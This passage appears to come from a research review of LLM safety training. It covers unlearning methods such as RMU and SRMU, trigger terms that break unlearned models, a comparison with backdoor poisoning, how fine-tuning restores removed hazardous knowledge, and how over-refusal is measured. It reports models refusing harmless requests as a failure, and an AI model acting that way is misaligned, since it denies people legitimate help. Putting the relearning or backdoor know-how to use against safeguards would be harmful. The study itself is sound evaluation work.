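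*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* measures this loss on Zephyr-7B and proposes a method, SRMU, to reduce it. In its high-overlap setting, the retain set comes from the same field as the forget set, and the two sets share 20.8% of their individual words in biology and 27.5% in cybersecurity. Adaptive RMU is a version of RMU that adjusts the target vector's length to that of the original representation. The hazardous score is the average of the WMDP biology and cyber scores, and all scores are percentages.

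| Method | WikiText retained: MMLU | WikiText retained: hazardous | Same field retained: MMLU | Same field retained: hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.5 | 54.7 | 58.5 | 54.7 |
| RMU | 56.9 | 28.4 | 51.9 | 44.8 |
| Adaptive RMU | 55.0 | 26.0 | 51.2 | 43.5 |
| SRMU | 57.1 | 27.2 | 52.5 | 37.7 |

When the retain text came from the same field as the targeted knowledge instead of from Wikipedia, RMU removed much less of the targeted knowledge, as expected when the two losses conflict. More surprisingly, it also lowered the MMLU score by 5 more points. One likely reason is that biology papers and computing texts protect less of the knowledge needed for subjects like history and law than Wikipedia articles do.

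SRMU replaces RMU's random target with one that depends on how active each entry of the vector is on the two kinds of text:

$$\mathbf{t} = c\,\mathbf{V}\odot\mathbf{I}, \qquad I_i \propto \ln\Big(1 + \frac{v_{f,i}}{v_{r,i}+\epsilon}\Big)$$

Here $v_{f,i}$ and $v_{r,i}$ are the average activations of entry $i$ on forget and retain text, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The vector $\mathbf{V}$ assigns each entry a random sign, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The importance values $I_i$ are scaled so that the largest is 1.

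Suppose one entry averages 4 on forget text and 1 on retain text, and another averages 1 and 4. The logarithms are 1.61 and 0.22. If the first entry has the largest importance, dividing both by 1.61 gives 1 and 0.14. With $c = 10$, the targets are 10 and 1.4, each with a random sign. Training therefore pushes the first entry far from zero but keeps the second small.

However, the published formula still pulls the second entry toward plus or minus 1.4, whatever its value was in the original model. SRMU therefore varies how far it pushes each entry, but it can still change all of them.

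The importance values seem to help. Without them, and with WikiText as the retain set, MMLU fell to 51.7% instead of 57.1%, while the hazardous score was only about 2 points lower. The random signs mattered less. Replacing them with random non-negative numbers, much like RMU's, left MMLU at 56.7% and the hazardous score at 27.6%.

With WikiText as the retain set, SRMU's lead over RMU is too small to matter. Its lead is clearer when the retain and forget texts overlap, but SRMU still leaves 43% of the above-chance hazardous knowledge, compared with 67% for RMU. The results don't include scores for individual MMLU subjects, so we can't tell whether the biology papers preserved any virology knowledge, which would be the main reason to retain them.

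### A loss based on direction

Atil and colleagues tried to improve RMU by changing the loss instead of the retain set. Their version compares only the directions of representations and adjusts the retain weight during training. They tested it with WikiText as the retain set and scored each model by multiplying a forgetting score by its MMLU score, both corrected for guessing.

| Model | Original | RMU | Adaptive RMU | Cosine version |
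|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The scores look low partly because the maximum possible score depends on the original model's ability. A model that starts at 65% on MMLU can't score above 0.53, even if it loses all its hazardous knowledge and nothing else.

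The cosine version did best on three models but scored zero on Llama. Its MMLU accuracy there almost certainly collapsed to about chance, since the only other way to score zero is to answer every hazardous question correctly. Adaptive RMU failed in the same way on Mistral. Adjusting the retain weight automatically therefore does not always prevent this collapse. Like SRMU, the cosine version has only been tested on MMLU as a whole, so a high score is weak evidence that it preserves knowledge of virology or computer security.

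### Circuit breaking compared with filtered training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from learning hazardous biology. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, removing documents that contained at least two terms from a list of hazardous keywords. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. In one version, a classifier rechecked documents in the final phase, which reduced the share removed there from 9.4% to 5.0%. They also applied circuit breakers to a model trained on unfiltered data, and in some versions added latent adversarial training.

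Circuit breakers and filtering had similarly small effects on general capability. Circuit breakers suppressed hazardous knowledge better on multiple-choice questions, while filtering did so better when the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The tests leave out virology and medical genetics, so they don't show whether circuit breakers cause the same loss there as RMU. Filtering could also harm nearby subjects, especially since the researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little.

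Filtering and circuit breakers differ more clearly when the model doesn't need to remember anything. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats from the abstracts of research papers, and gave the models the abstract along with each question. The filtered models could find the answer in the abstract, but the models with circuit breakers still did poorly.

Circuit breakers can take away a model's ability to read about a subject, while filtering takes away only what it would have known. Losing that ability is a benefit if the user wants help with a weapon. But if the loss extends to harmless virology, a student couldn't get around it by pasting in a page of a textbook. The experiment doesn't test this, because all its questions concern biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the filtered model's ability to read can be useful to a provider that keeps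 its weights private, because the provider could give trusted users access to a database of sensitive papers.

### Benchmarks with overlapping questions

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) argue in *BLUR* that existing unlearning benchmarks make the problem look easier than it is, because the questions to forget and the questions to keep have little in common. They give the example of asking whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is a common medicine, but it is also botulinum toxin, which can be used as a weapon, so it is unclear what a well-trained model should answer.

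But BLUR doesn't contain many such questions. Its combined queries put a question to be forgotten next to an unrelated one. For WMDP, Hu and colleagues generated 713 harmless questions on seven college subjects, including biology and chemistry, and chose them to be separate from the hazardous ones. This tests whether a hazardous question disrupts the answer to a harmless one in the same prompt, but not whether the model still knows about neighboring topics such as Botox.

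A direct test of adjacent knowledge would need many questions like the one about Botox, and experts would have to decide in advance which ones the model should still answer. Ranking the questions by how close they are to the hazardous material would help developers see where the loss begins. MMLU's virology section is a poor substitute because nobody has separated its harmless questions from the hazardous ones.

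BLUR also provides texts for testing how easily forgotten knowledge returns with further training. For WMDP, these are closely related text, general college biology and meaningless placeholder text, ordered from nearest to furthest from the forgotten material. Hu and colleagues note that models can regain some forgotten biosecurity knowledge after fine-tuning on harmless general-purpose data. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breakers quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on WikiText, while the filtered models' hazardous knowledge did not increase. A developer who tried to restore a model's lost virology knowledge by training it on a few textbooks could therefore bring back the hazardous knowledge as well.

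## Why can one term from the targeted domain spoil a harmless answer?

Unlearning can also make a model fail at questions from unrelated fields that contain a term from the targeted text. Standard tests tend to miss this because they use separate sets of questions to measure forgetting and retention. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% did this. When they combined content to be forgotten and content to be retained in ordinary questions, some unlearned models failed badly.

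Ling and colleagues saw a similar failure when they put a whole hazardous question before a harmless one. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, tested a much smaller change, replacing one wrong answer in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes Covid. The term appears often in the targeted biology papers.

### An anatomy question with a virus in it

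One sample question is how pressure on the facial nerve where it leaves the skull affects that side of the face.

| Option | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | paralysis of the facial muscles | unchanged |
| B | paralysis and loss of taste | unchanged |
| C | paralysis, loss of taste and loss of tears | SARS-CoV-19 |
| D | paralysis, loss of taste and tears, and less saliva | unchanged |

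(The sample has "SARS-CoV-19", which isn't the name of any virus. The main text has "SARS-CoV-2".)

The altered question should be easier, since option C is now obviously wrong. The original Zephyr-7B scored slightly higher on the altered questions (59.8%) than on the unaltered ones (58.4%).

RMU's forget loss applies to every token in the targeted papers, including ordinary words. In a paper about SARS-CoV-2, it pushes the representation of "patients" toward a random vector, while the retain loss holds the representation of the same word in place in a Wikipedia article. The model can satisfy both losses only by representing "patients" differently depending on the surrounding text, and a term like "SARS-CoV-2" is a very reliable clue to which kind of text it is.

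The retain set, WikiText, dates from 2016, about three years before SARS-CoV-2 emerged, so it has no examples from which the model could learn that the term also appears in harmless text. This makes "SARS-CoV-2" an extreme case. A word like "vaccine", which Wikipedia uses in many harmless contexts, may do less damage.

In the anatomy question, the question text and options A and B keep their usual representations because each token takes in information only from earlier tokens, and these come before the term. The term's own representation moves toward the random vector, which can disturb the representations of option D and the final word "Answer:". The model chooses its letter from the representation at the end of the prompt, so it can get the question wrong even though it processed the correct option normally.

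### Accuracy with and without the term

Dang and colleagues used RMU and eight other methods to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B. The random steering vector method is a variant of RMU that adds a random vector to the original representation instead of replacing that representation. NPO, its simplified form SimNPO, and DPO work on the model's output. The table gives two scores for each of these three methods, the first with a KL retain loss and the second with a squared-error retain loss.

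| Method | MMLU, % | MMLU with the term, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 59.8 |
| RMU | 56.8 | 47.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 56.7 | 43.3 |
| Random steering vector | 56.6 | 48.8 |
| NPO | 55.8 / 56.2 | 29.4 / 43.2 |
| DPO | 53.7 / 53.5 | 40.8 / 24.9 |
| SimNPO | 55.9 / 55.9 | 33.3 / 31.2 |

The term lowered RMU's score by 9.5 points. The test has about 14,000 questions, so a drop that large can't be noise in the test, although each method appears to have only one training run.

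RMU did even worse on two other models, with its score falling from 60.3% to 34.4% on Llama-3-8B and from 58.2% to 27.2% on Mistral-7B. Guessing at random among the answers other than the virus would get a third of the questions right. The large gap between Mistral and Zephyr is hard to explain, because Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral and the RMU settings were the same.

Most output-level methods did worse than RMU on Zephyr, but on Mistral one of them, NPO, scored 31.4% with the term, 4.2 points more than RMU. The Mistral result doesn't support Dang and colleagues' conclusion that representation-level methods are consistently more robust.

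Accuracy on the altered questions tended to fall as the RMU target vector got longer, so Dang and colleagues recommend applying the loss at an early layer, where a shorter target is enough. Of the other phrases they tried from the targeted papers, those closest in meaning to their source paper lowered accuracy the most. This makes it less likely that the unlearned models were simply confused by an out-of-place answer.

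### How far the backdoor comparison goes

Dang and colleagues compare this failure to a *backdoor*. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds poisoned examples to a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until a trigger, such as a rare word, appears in its input. In their comparison, the forget set is the poisoned data, its terms are the triggers, the random vector is the response the attacker wants, and training on the retain set acts as a defence.

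The comparison fits partly because the model does well on ordinary tests, so a developer who never tries the trigger won't notice the problem. The original knowledge also seems to remain largely in place. When the researchers calculated the direction that RMU had added to the representations and removed it, accuracy on hazardous biology questions rose from 28.0% to 64.0%, almost the original model's 64.5%.

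However, no attacker chose these triggers, and there are many of them, some stronger than others, rather than a single secret word. The response is also less specific than in a typical backdoor, because a random vector doesn't correspond to any particular answer. Dang and colleagues say the output may be fluent but wrong, or nonsense, and stress that the model doesn't learn a new malicious ability.

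The biggest difference from a backdoor is that the developer wants to keep part of the term's effect. Someone who finds a backdoor wants the trigger to stop working altogether, whereas an RMU developer wants the model to keep failing when "SARS-CoV-2" appears in a question about making the virus more dangerous, but not when it appears in the anatomy question. Removing the effect completely would undo the unlearning.

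### Adding noise to the retain representations

The proposed remedy, *random noise augmentation*, makes a small change to the retain loss. During training, it adds a random vector $\boldsymbol\delta$ to the original model's representation of each retained text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h_\theta(x_r) - (h_0(x_r)+\boldsymbol\delta)\rVert_2^2, \qquad \boldsymbol\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{0},\nu\mathbf{I})$$

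Each entry of $\boldsymbol\delta$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\nu$. The aim is to make the model less sensitive to small disturbances in harmless text, including those from a targeted term. The theoretical argument has four steps:

1. Treat the term's effect on the representation as random noise with variance $\eta$. For small disturbances, the change in the model's loss is roughly the disturbance multiplied by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the loss is.
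2. Assume that the model trained with noise has its own random disturbance, with variance $\nu$, both with and without the term.
3. Count the term's effect as rejected if the new disturbances cancel or reverse the change in loss.
4. Calculate the probability of this from the ratio of two normally distributed numbers.

The result is

$$P \approx \frac12 - \frac1\pi\arctan\left(\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\lVert \mathbf{g}'\rVert/\lVert \mathbf{g}\rVert}\right)$$

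where $\mathbf{g}'$ and $\mathbf{g}$ are the gradients with and without the term. If they have the same length and the two variances are equal, the probability is 35%. Making the added noise four times as large as the term's raises it to 42%. (The formula adds the two gradient lengths, but the variances in the proof call for the square root of the sum of their squares. With that correction, the first figure is 30%.)

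This guarantee is weak because the probability can never exceed 50%, although Dang and colleagues introduce the result as holding with high probability. At that limit, the added noise is so large that the term's effect hardly matters, and the loss is as likely to fall as to rise.

The second step is also doubtful. Developers add the noise only during training, and the finished model computes the same representation every time it gets the same text. For RMU, the noise doesn't change the average training signal, because the expected value of the new retain loss is the old loss plus a constant. Any benefit must come from the noise making individual training steps more erratic. This could help, and Dang and colleagues suggest that it makes the loss change more smoothly around retained representations. But the experiments are stronger evidence for the remedy than the theorem is.

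### What the noise gains and costs

The table gives scores without and with added noise, in percent.

| Model and method | MMLU with the term | Hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 47.3 → 52.3 | 28.2 → 29.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, Adaptive RMU | 43.3 → 56.6 | 28.6 → 30.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, random steering vector | 48.8 → 56.4 | 28.4 → 29.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 34.4 → 47.3 | 31.4 → 34.6 |
| Mistral-7B, RMU | 27.2 → 42.2 | 31.7 → 31.7 |

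The noise improved every score on the altered questions and changed ordinary MMLU scores by at most half a point. The output-level methods gained between 3 and 31 points on the altered questions. The noise also raised Llama-3's college biology score after RMU from 34.7% to 60.4%, so some of the loss in neighbouring subjects may have the same cause.

For RMU on Zephyr, the remedy closed only 40% of the gap to the original model. Weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small, provided about half of that gain. The noise didn't help RMU with phrases from the targeted papers. Without noise, its score fell from 52.7% with the shortest phrases to 41.8% with the longest, which were eight times as long. With noise, it fell from 52.1% to 41.4%. Dang and colleagues tried ten noise levels and reported the best, so the reported gains are probably somewhat too high.

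The drawback of training with noise is weaker unlearning. Hazardous knowledge scores rose by up to 3.2 points in the table, and the models relearned the removed knowledge faster when the researchers fine-tuned them. They also recovered more of it after fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text.

In a separate test on news articles, a very strong version of RMU cut the model's score on the articles to be forgotten from 64.2 to 13.7, and its score on the retained ones from 64.2 to 18.0. Adding noise raised these scores to 53.9 and 51.0, so it restored unwanted knowledge along with the rest. Some of the benefit in the main experiments might therefore come from weaker unlearning. One could check this by shortening RMU's target vector until its hazardous knowledge score matched that of the version with noise, then comparing the two on the altered questions.

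### A later test and other explanations

Peleg and colleagues found the same kind of failure when the targeted word was in the question itself. They asked which letter is the first to repeat in the word "Challenger". The original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct correctly answered L, while the RMU version wrote "in the" and then repeated the word "Answer".

The RMU-trained model failed on every prompt with the capitalised "Challenger" but was unaffected by the lowercase "challenger". This is good evidence that the model responds to particular tokens, since capitalisation hardly changes the meaning of a question about spelling. The result fits less well with the explanation that *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* gives, which is that targeted and harmless subjects share regions of representation space. Such overlap could still explain why some terms do more damage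 than others.

RMU lowered the score from 70% to 56% on the harmless questions that reuse words from the disaster. On the same questions, GradDiff scored 42%, NPO 58% and two other output-level methods 64%, while JensUn++ matched the original model's 70%. The set seems to contain only about 50 questions, so the smaller differences could be chance, but the results don't support the idea that representation-level methods are generally more robust.

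JensUn, the predecessor of JensUn++, was one of the two methods that scored 64%. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tested it on 4,000 versions of harmless questions about neighbouring topics and found that 4.2% of the answers were refusals or repeated pieces of a refusal. The rate ranged from 0.5% for space missions to 9.0% for topics close to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes. These questions came from the retain set, so the rate on new questions could be higher.

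Peleg and colleagues recommend adding harmless uses of the targeted words to the retain set. This addresses the cause more directly than random noise does, but the developer must predict which words will become triggers. Adding these uses also didn't make RMU a good unlearning method, since direct and indirect questions still recovered 68% of the facts it was supposed to remove, and reversed questions recovered 96%.

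*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) offers a different explanation for damage to harmless answers. The unlearning loss doesn't distinguish relevant from irrelevant words in the targeted text, so training can make the model stop relying on ordinary words in its prompt. In the most extreme cases, the model used none of the prompt and wrote nonsense. This can't be the main cause of RMU's failure on Zephyr if it affects all prompts, because the model still scored 56.8% on ordinary MMLU questions. But a targeted term might make the model stop using the other words in any prompt that contains it. Measuring how much the model relies on each word, with and without the term, would test this.

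### Who would be affected

This failure could affect people who have nothing to do with virology or cybersecurity. A school secretary might ask a model to shorten an attendance policy that mentions SARS-CoV-2, or a bookkeeper might paste in an invoice that names a hacking tool. A term that disrupts an RMU model may lead to a fluent wrong answer, rather than the refusal that single words trigger in circuit breaker models, and the user would have no reason to suspect the term.

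Long documents carry more risk. If one paragraph in 100 contained a term from the targeted domain, a 50-paragraph report would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one. In a chat, a term from an early message could affect later answers, since it stays in the text the model processes. Neither effect has been tested directly yet, and most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. A useful experiment would insert targeted terms at different points in long documents and check the model's summaries for errors.

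## Can the published tradeoffs be compared across methods?

Raw scores mostly can't be compared across papers. Each paper's changes from its own baseline are easier to compare, but they still depend on the researchers' choice of prompts, judge and training strength.

### Different baselines for the same model

The unmodified Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 65.6% on MMLU when Zou and colleagues tested it and 68.3% when Lu and colleagues did. This 2.7-point gap is more than four times the MMLU loss that either group reports for its own method. Comparing the two papers' scores for their trained models, 65.0% for circuit breakers and 67.9% for X-Boundary, therefore exaggerates how much more knowledge X-Boundary preserves. The circuit breaker model that Lu and colleagues trained themselves scored 67.7%, only 0.2 points below X-Boundary.

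Other baselines differ too. All the scores below are for original models, before any of the safety training discussed here.

| Model and test | Scores |
|---|---|
| Llama-3, MMLU, % correct | 63.8 (Sheshadri and colleagues), 65.6 (Zou and colleagues), 68.3 (Lu and colleagues) |
| Llama-3, MT-Bench | 6.44 (Wertheizer and colleagues), 7.84 (Yousefpour and colleagues), 8.05 (Zou and colleagues) |
| Llama-3, OR-Bench Hard, % refused | 65.2 (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 66.0 (Wertheizer and colleagues) |
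| Mistral, OR-Bench Hard, % refused | 14.5 (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 22.1 (Wertheizer and colleagues) |
| Mistral, PHTest, % refused | 4.3 (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 13.0 (Lu and colleagues) |

Small differences in procedure can cause such gaps. One is whether evaluators wrap each question in the model's chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a study of building safety into a model from the start of training, uses the template on MMLU for its fine-tuned models but not for its base models.

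*AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a shared toolbox for safety tests, lists several less visible causes of differences between results. Some widely used copies of open models come with nonstandard templates or the wrong end-of-text markers. Some templates insert the current date, so repeating a test on another day changes the prompt. Processing prompts in batches can also change the answers. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, yet with ordinary batching it wrote the same 256 tokens as it did for single prompts only 19% of the time. A corrected implementation raised this to 71%.

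Subtracting each paper's own baseline removes much of the problem of different starting scores. Circuit breakers lowered Llama-3's MMLU score by 0.6 points in both papers, even though the starting scores differed. Subtraction works less well for over-refusal, because the starting rate limits how far it can rise or fall. A model that refuses 66% of the prompts can get worse by at most 34 points, while one that refuses 4% can improve by at most 4.

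Comparison is also harder when a method works only under the conditions of its training. *AdversariaLLM* gives the example of a model trained with one system message (the developer's standing instructions) and tested with another. The model might seem both safer and more prone to over-refusal with the training message than with the other one. A fair test would therefore run every model with the same set of system messages, including those used in training.

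### How uncertain are the refusal rates?

Refusals on ordinary requests are rare, so even 500 prompts give an imprecise rate. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for a share $\hat p$ measured on $n$ prompts, and it works better for small shares than the usual "plus or minus two standard errors":

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

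The table applies it to results for Llama-3.

| Test and model | Refused | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, original | 11 of 500 (2.2%) | 1.2% to 3.9% |
| WildChat, circuit breakers | 31 of 500 (6.2%) | 4.4% to 8.7% |
| XSTest, original | 17 of 250 (6.8%) | 4.3% to 10.6% |
| XSTest, X-Boundary | 21 of 250 (8.4%) | 5.6% to 12.5% |
| XSTest, circuit breakers | 59 of 250 (23.6%) | 18.8% to 29.2% |

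The two WildChat intervals don't overlap, so circuit breakers almost certainly increased refusals, but the increase could be well below or above 4 points. On XSTest, X-Boundary clearly refused less than circuit breakers. It is unclear whether X-Boundary refused more than the original model, because the measured rise is 1.6 points and the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 6.

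Both models in each comparison answered the same prompts, so a better analysis would look at the prompts where their results differ. On WildChat, Mistral's refusals rose from 10 to 17. If the trained model refused the same 10 requests and 7 more, a split that uneven would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. If the two models refused entirely different requests, the chance would be about 25%. Both cases give the same totals, so distinguishing them requires results for each prompt, which researchers could publish with almost no extra work.

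*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reports intervals for its comparison of three output-level training methods. Llama-3.1-8B refused 59.6% of the 250 safe XSTest prompts after supervised fine-tuning (interval 54.0% to 65.2%) and 34.4% after preference training (interval 28.8% to 40.0%). The intervals come from bootstrapping, which means recalculating the refusal rate on many random resamples of the results.

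Bootstrapping can't measure uncertainty when a sample contains no harmful answers, because every resample also contains none. One of the Gemma models gave no harmful answers to 420 attack prompts, so its bootstrap interval runs from 0.0% to 0.0%. The Wilson formula puts the upper limit at 0.9%. The same caution applies to the zeros in the circuit breaker results.

None of these intervals accounts for variation between training runs, so a method that got a lucky run would still have a narrow interval around its score.

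### One benchmark name, many sets of prompts

Papers often use the same benchmark name for different samples. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* uses 214 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, while Yu and colleagues kept 100 for their test of ReFAT. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *When LLM Defenses Backfire* that they used 200 safe prompts and 250 unsafe ones, but XSTest has 250 safe and 200 unsafe. They may have swapped the two numbers in the text, because most of their results on the unsafe prompts are multiples of half a percentage point, which would fit 200 prompts.

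The OR-Bench samples differ more. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* uses 962 hand-filtered prompts, and *AdversariaLLM* uses 1,000 from the hard subset. As a result, the original Llama-3's refusal rate ranges from 4% to 66% across the samples described earlier. An over-refusal rate on OR-Bench therefore means little unless the paper names the sample and preferably publishes it.

### String matching, model judges and human readers

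The choice of judge can change a refusal rate by a third or more. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six commercial models on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets. Most of the prompts were harmless, but 601 were harmful and 1,149 were disputed. An answer counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies both labelled it one. The table compares this method with string matching, which looks for stock refusal phrases.

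| Model | Refused according to string matching, % | Refused according to both judges, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 32.8 | 20.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.0 | 11.5 |

GPT-5 mini often opens with a phrase typical of refusals and then answers anyway, while Opus 5 tends to refuse in conversational language. String matching therefore overcounts refusals by GPT-5 mini and undercounts those by Opus 5. It makes GPT-5 mini look almost five times as likely to refuse as Opus 5, but the judges found it less than twice as likely.

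The judges make mistakes too. Jordan labelled 100 answers by hand, mostly of kinds the judges seemed likely to get wrong. The two judges agreed on 89 of them, and Jordan agreed with their verdict on 81 of those. In seven of the other eight, the judges called the answer a refusal when Jordan thought the model had complied.

There is also evidence in favour of string matching. Nguyen and colleagues defend their use of it by citing a 2025 study in which string matching came close to the judgements of three people who labelled answers to XSTest and OKTest. They also tried LlamaGuard-3, a model that detects harmful content. It found no over-refusal in a Gemma model for which string matching found 36%, which makes sense because a polite refusal is harmless text. A sophisticated model can therefore judge over-refusal less accurately than a list of phrases if it was built to detect something else.

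Both findings can be right. String matching should work well when prompts are short and simple and models refuse in stock phrases, and poorly when models write more varied answers. Before relying on it, researchers could compare its results with human labels for a hundred or so answers from the models they are testing.

String matching also doesn't detect gibberish, which a model may produce after representation-level training. Under the usual rule, which *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes, an answer counts as a refusal only if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Suppose a model gets 100 harmless questions, refuses 10, answers 30 with gibberish and answers 60 properly. By this rule, over-refusal is 10%, although 40% of the questions got no useful answer.

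Counting garbled answers as well as refusals can reverse a ranking, as it did in the AnchorRep comparison on OR-Bench Hard. The circuit breaker version of Llama-3 refused least often. But assuming no answer counted as both refused and garbled, only about 6% of its answers were usable, compared with 34% for the original model.

Over-refusal rates also depend on how a paper counts partial answers. *OPIUM* (2026), which describes a way to adjust representations while a model runs, sorts answers to 318 FalseReject prompts into refusals, safe partial answers and full answers. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B answered 61.3% of the prompts fully and 94.3% at least partly, so its over-refusal rate is about 39% if partial answers count as refusals and 6% if they don't. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* counts partial refusals as over-refusal, though someone who asks how to store bleach safely might or might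 not be satisfied with half the advice.

### Tests that have become too easy

The older over-refusal tests can no longer separate current commercial models. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among Jordan's six models.

| Test | Harmless prompts | Lowest refusal rate, % | Highest refusal rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| OKTest | 300 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| PHTest | 2,027 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
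| OR-Bench Hard | 1,319 | 6.2 | 32.8 |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2 | 45.2 |

On XSTest, the best and worst models differ by six prompts, and their refusal rates are near zero. The test can still detect a method that causes over-refusal, since rates this low have plenty of room to rise. Circuit breakers and ordinary fine-tuning both raised XSTest refusals well above these levels in smaller models. But the test can't show that a new method improves on a model that already refuses almost nothing, and it can barely separate two methods that both cause little over-refusal.

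These rates include only refusals that the model wrote. Commercial providers also run classifiers that can block a request before the model answers. On OR-Bench Hard, Opus 5 itself refused 6.2% of the prompts, the lowest rate of the six, but a classifier blocked another 17.4%. Counting both would raise its rate to 23.6%, the third highest. Which part of the system refused matters for studying the effect of training, even if it makes no difference to a user. Comparing circuit breakers with a commercial model, as Zou and colleagues did with Claude 3 Opus, therefore requires knowing whether the model or a classifier produced each refusal.

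### Why one point per method isn't enough

Even with identical prompts and judges, a comparison at a single operating point can favour either of two methods, depending on which point is chosen. The invented numbers below illustrate this. Each cell gives the attack success rate and the share of harmless prompts refused, in percent.

| Strength of training | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 30 / 4 | 30 / 10 |
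| Medium | 20 / 8 | 20 / 13 |
| Strong | 12 / 30 | 12 / 18 |

At the gentle and medium settings, A is as safe as B and refuses fewer harmless prompts. At the strong setting, B is better by 12 points. A is the better choice for a developer who can accept a 20% attack success rate, but not for one who needs 12%.

Now suppose each method's inventors publish only one point, 20 / 8 for A and 12 / 18 for B. These points don't show which method is better, because one model is safer and the other is more helpful. B's inventors could also train A at the strong setting as their baseline and truthfully report that B causes much less over-refusal at equal safety. A's inventors could truthfully report the reverse at the medium setting.

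The comparison of X-Boundary with circuit breakers reports only one setting of each method per model. On Llama-3, the two methods were about equally safe and X-Boundary had the lower refusal rate, but this doesn't show how they would compare at weaker or stronger levels of protection. On Qwen and Mistral, X-Boundary let slightly more attacks through, so part of its lower refusal rate could come from gentler training.

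Rankings also change from one model to another. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang and colleagues tested 11 defences that don't change the weights on six open models. One of them, PriorityGoal, tells the model to put safety before helpfulness. It did best of the 11 on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which complied with 7.5% of unsafe prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised compliance with unsafe prompts from 7.5% without a defence to 25.6%. A tradeoff curve measured on Llama-3 could be just as poor a guide to how a method affects other models.

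### What combined scores assume

Some papers combine safety with capability loss or over-refusal in a single number to get a clear ranking. Any such number depends on the weight given to each part. The mean of the attack success rate (ASR) and the over-refusal rate (ORR) weights the two equally. It gives the same ranking as Youden's J, since $J = (1-\mathrm{ASR}) - \mathrm{ORR}$ and the mean is therefore $(1-J)/2$.

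To see what equal weights imply, let $\pi$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $c_h$ the damage from one harmful answer and $c_b$ the damage from one needless refusal. If the test rates held in real use, the average damage per request would be

$$C = \pi\,c_h\,\mathrm{ASR} + (1-\pi)\,c_b\,\mathrm{ORR}$$

The rates of harmful answers and needless refusals get equal weight only if $c_h/c_b = (1-\pi)/\pi$, where $\pi$ is the fraction of requests that are harmful, and $c_h$ and $c_b$ measure how bad a harmful answer and a needless refusal are. If one request in 100 is harmful, a harmful answer then counts as much as 99 needless refusals. If one in 1,000 is harmful, it counts as much as 999. That ratio may be too low for working instructions for a nerve agent and too high for an insulting limerick. A benchmark average hides this judgement, which the developer has to make.

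J can also give two very different models the same score. On the rough calculation made earlier, circuit breakers left Llama-3's J unchanged when the harmless prompts came from OR-Bench. One might think they only made the model more cautious. But consider a developer who refuses a random 36% of all requests to the original model. This would raise OR-Bench refusals from 4% to the same 38.5% as circuit breakers, and lower the attack success rate from 38.1% to about 24%. Circuit breakers lowered it to 3.8%. They are therefore far better than random caution, though these figures come from two different studies. (Random refusals would also do little against an attacker who could try again.)

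Yousefpour and colleagues rank their models by the average of three scores: safety, compliance with harmless requests and general capability. Recalculated from the scores given earlier, the average for Llama-3 is 83.2 with RepBend, 81.6 with retrained circuit breakers, 73.9 with no extra training and 72.9 with RMU. RMU ranks below no extra training even though it cut the attack success rate from 34.0% to 10.8%. A developer who cared mainly about misuse would prefer RMU to no extra training.

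The choice of attacks matters as much as the weighting. Without the attack that optimises the vectors entering the first layer, RepBend and retrained circuit breakers tie at about 83.2. Zou and colleagues call this attack unrealistically strong because users of a hosted model can send only text. RepBend therefore wins only if the developer expects attackers to have the model's weights.

Averages of benchmarks have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* averages the refusal rates on 962 OR-Bench prompts and 214 XSTest prompts, so each XSTest prompt counts about four and a half times as much as each OR-Bench prompt. That weighting may be fine, but few people would choose it deliberately.

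### Holding one side fixed

Methods can be ranked without weights if they all have the same cost. Zou and colleagues equalized the cost in the probe comparison described earlier by matching refusal rates on WildChat. They also trained the probes on the same harmful and retain sets, so differences in training data can't explain the result.

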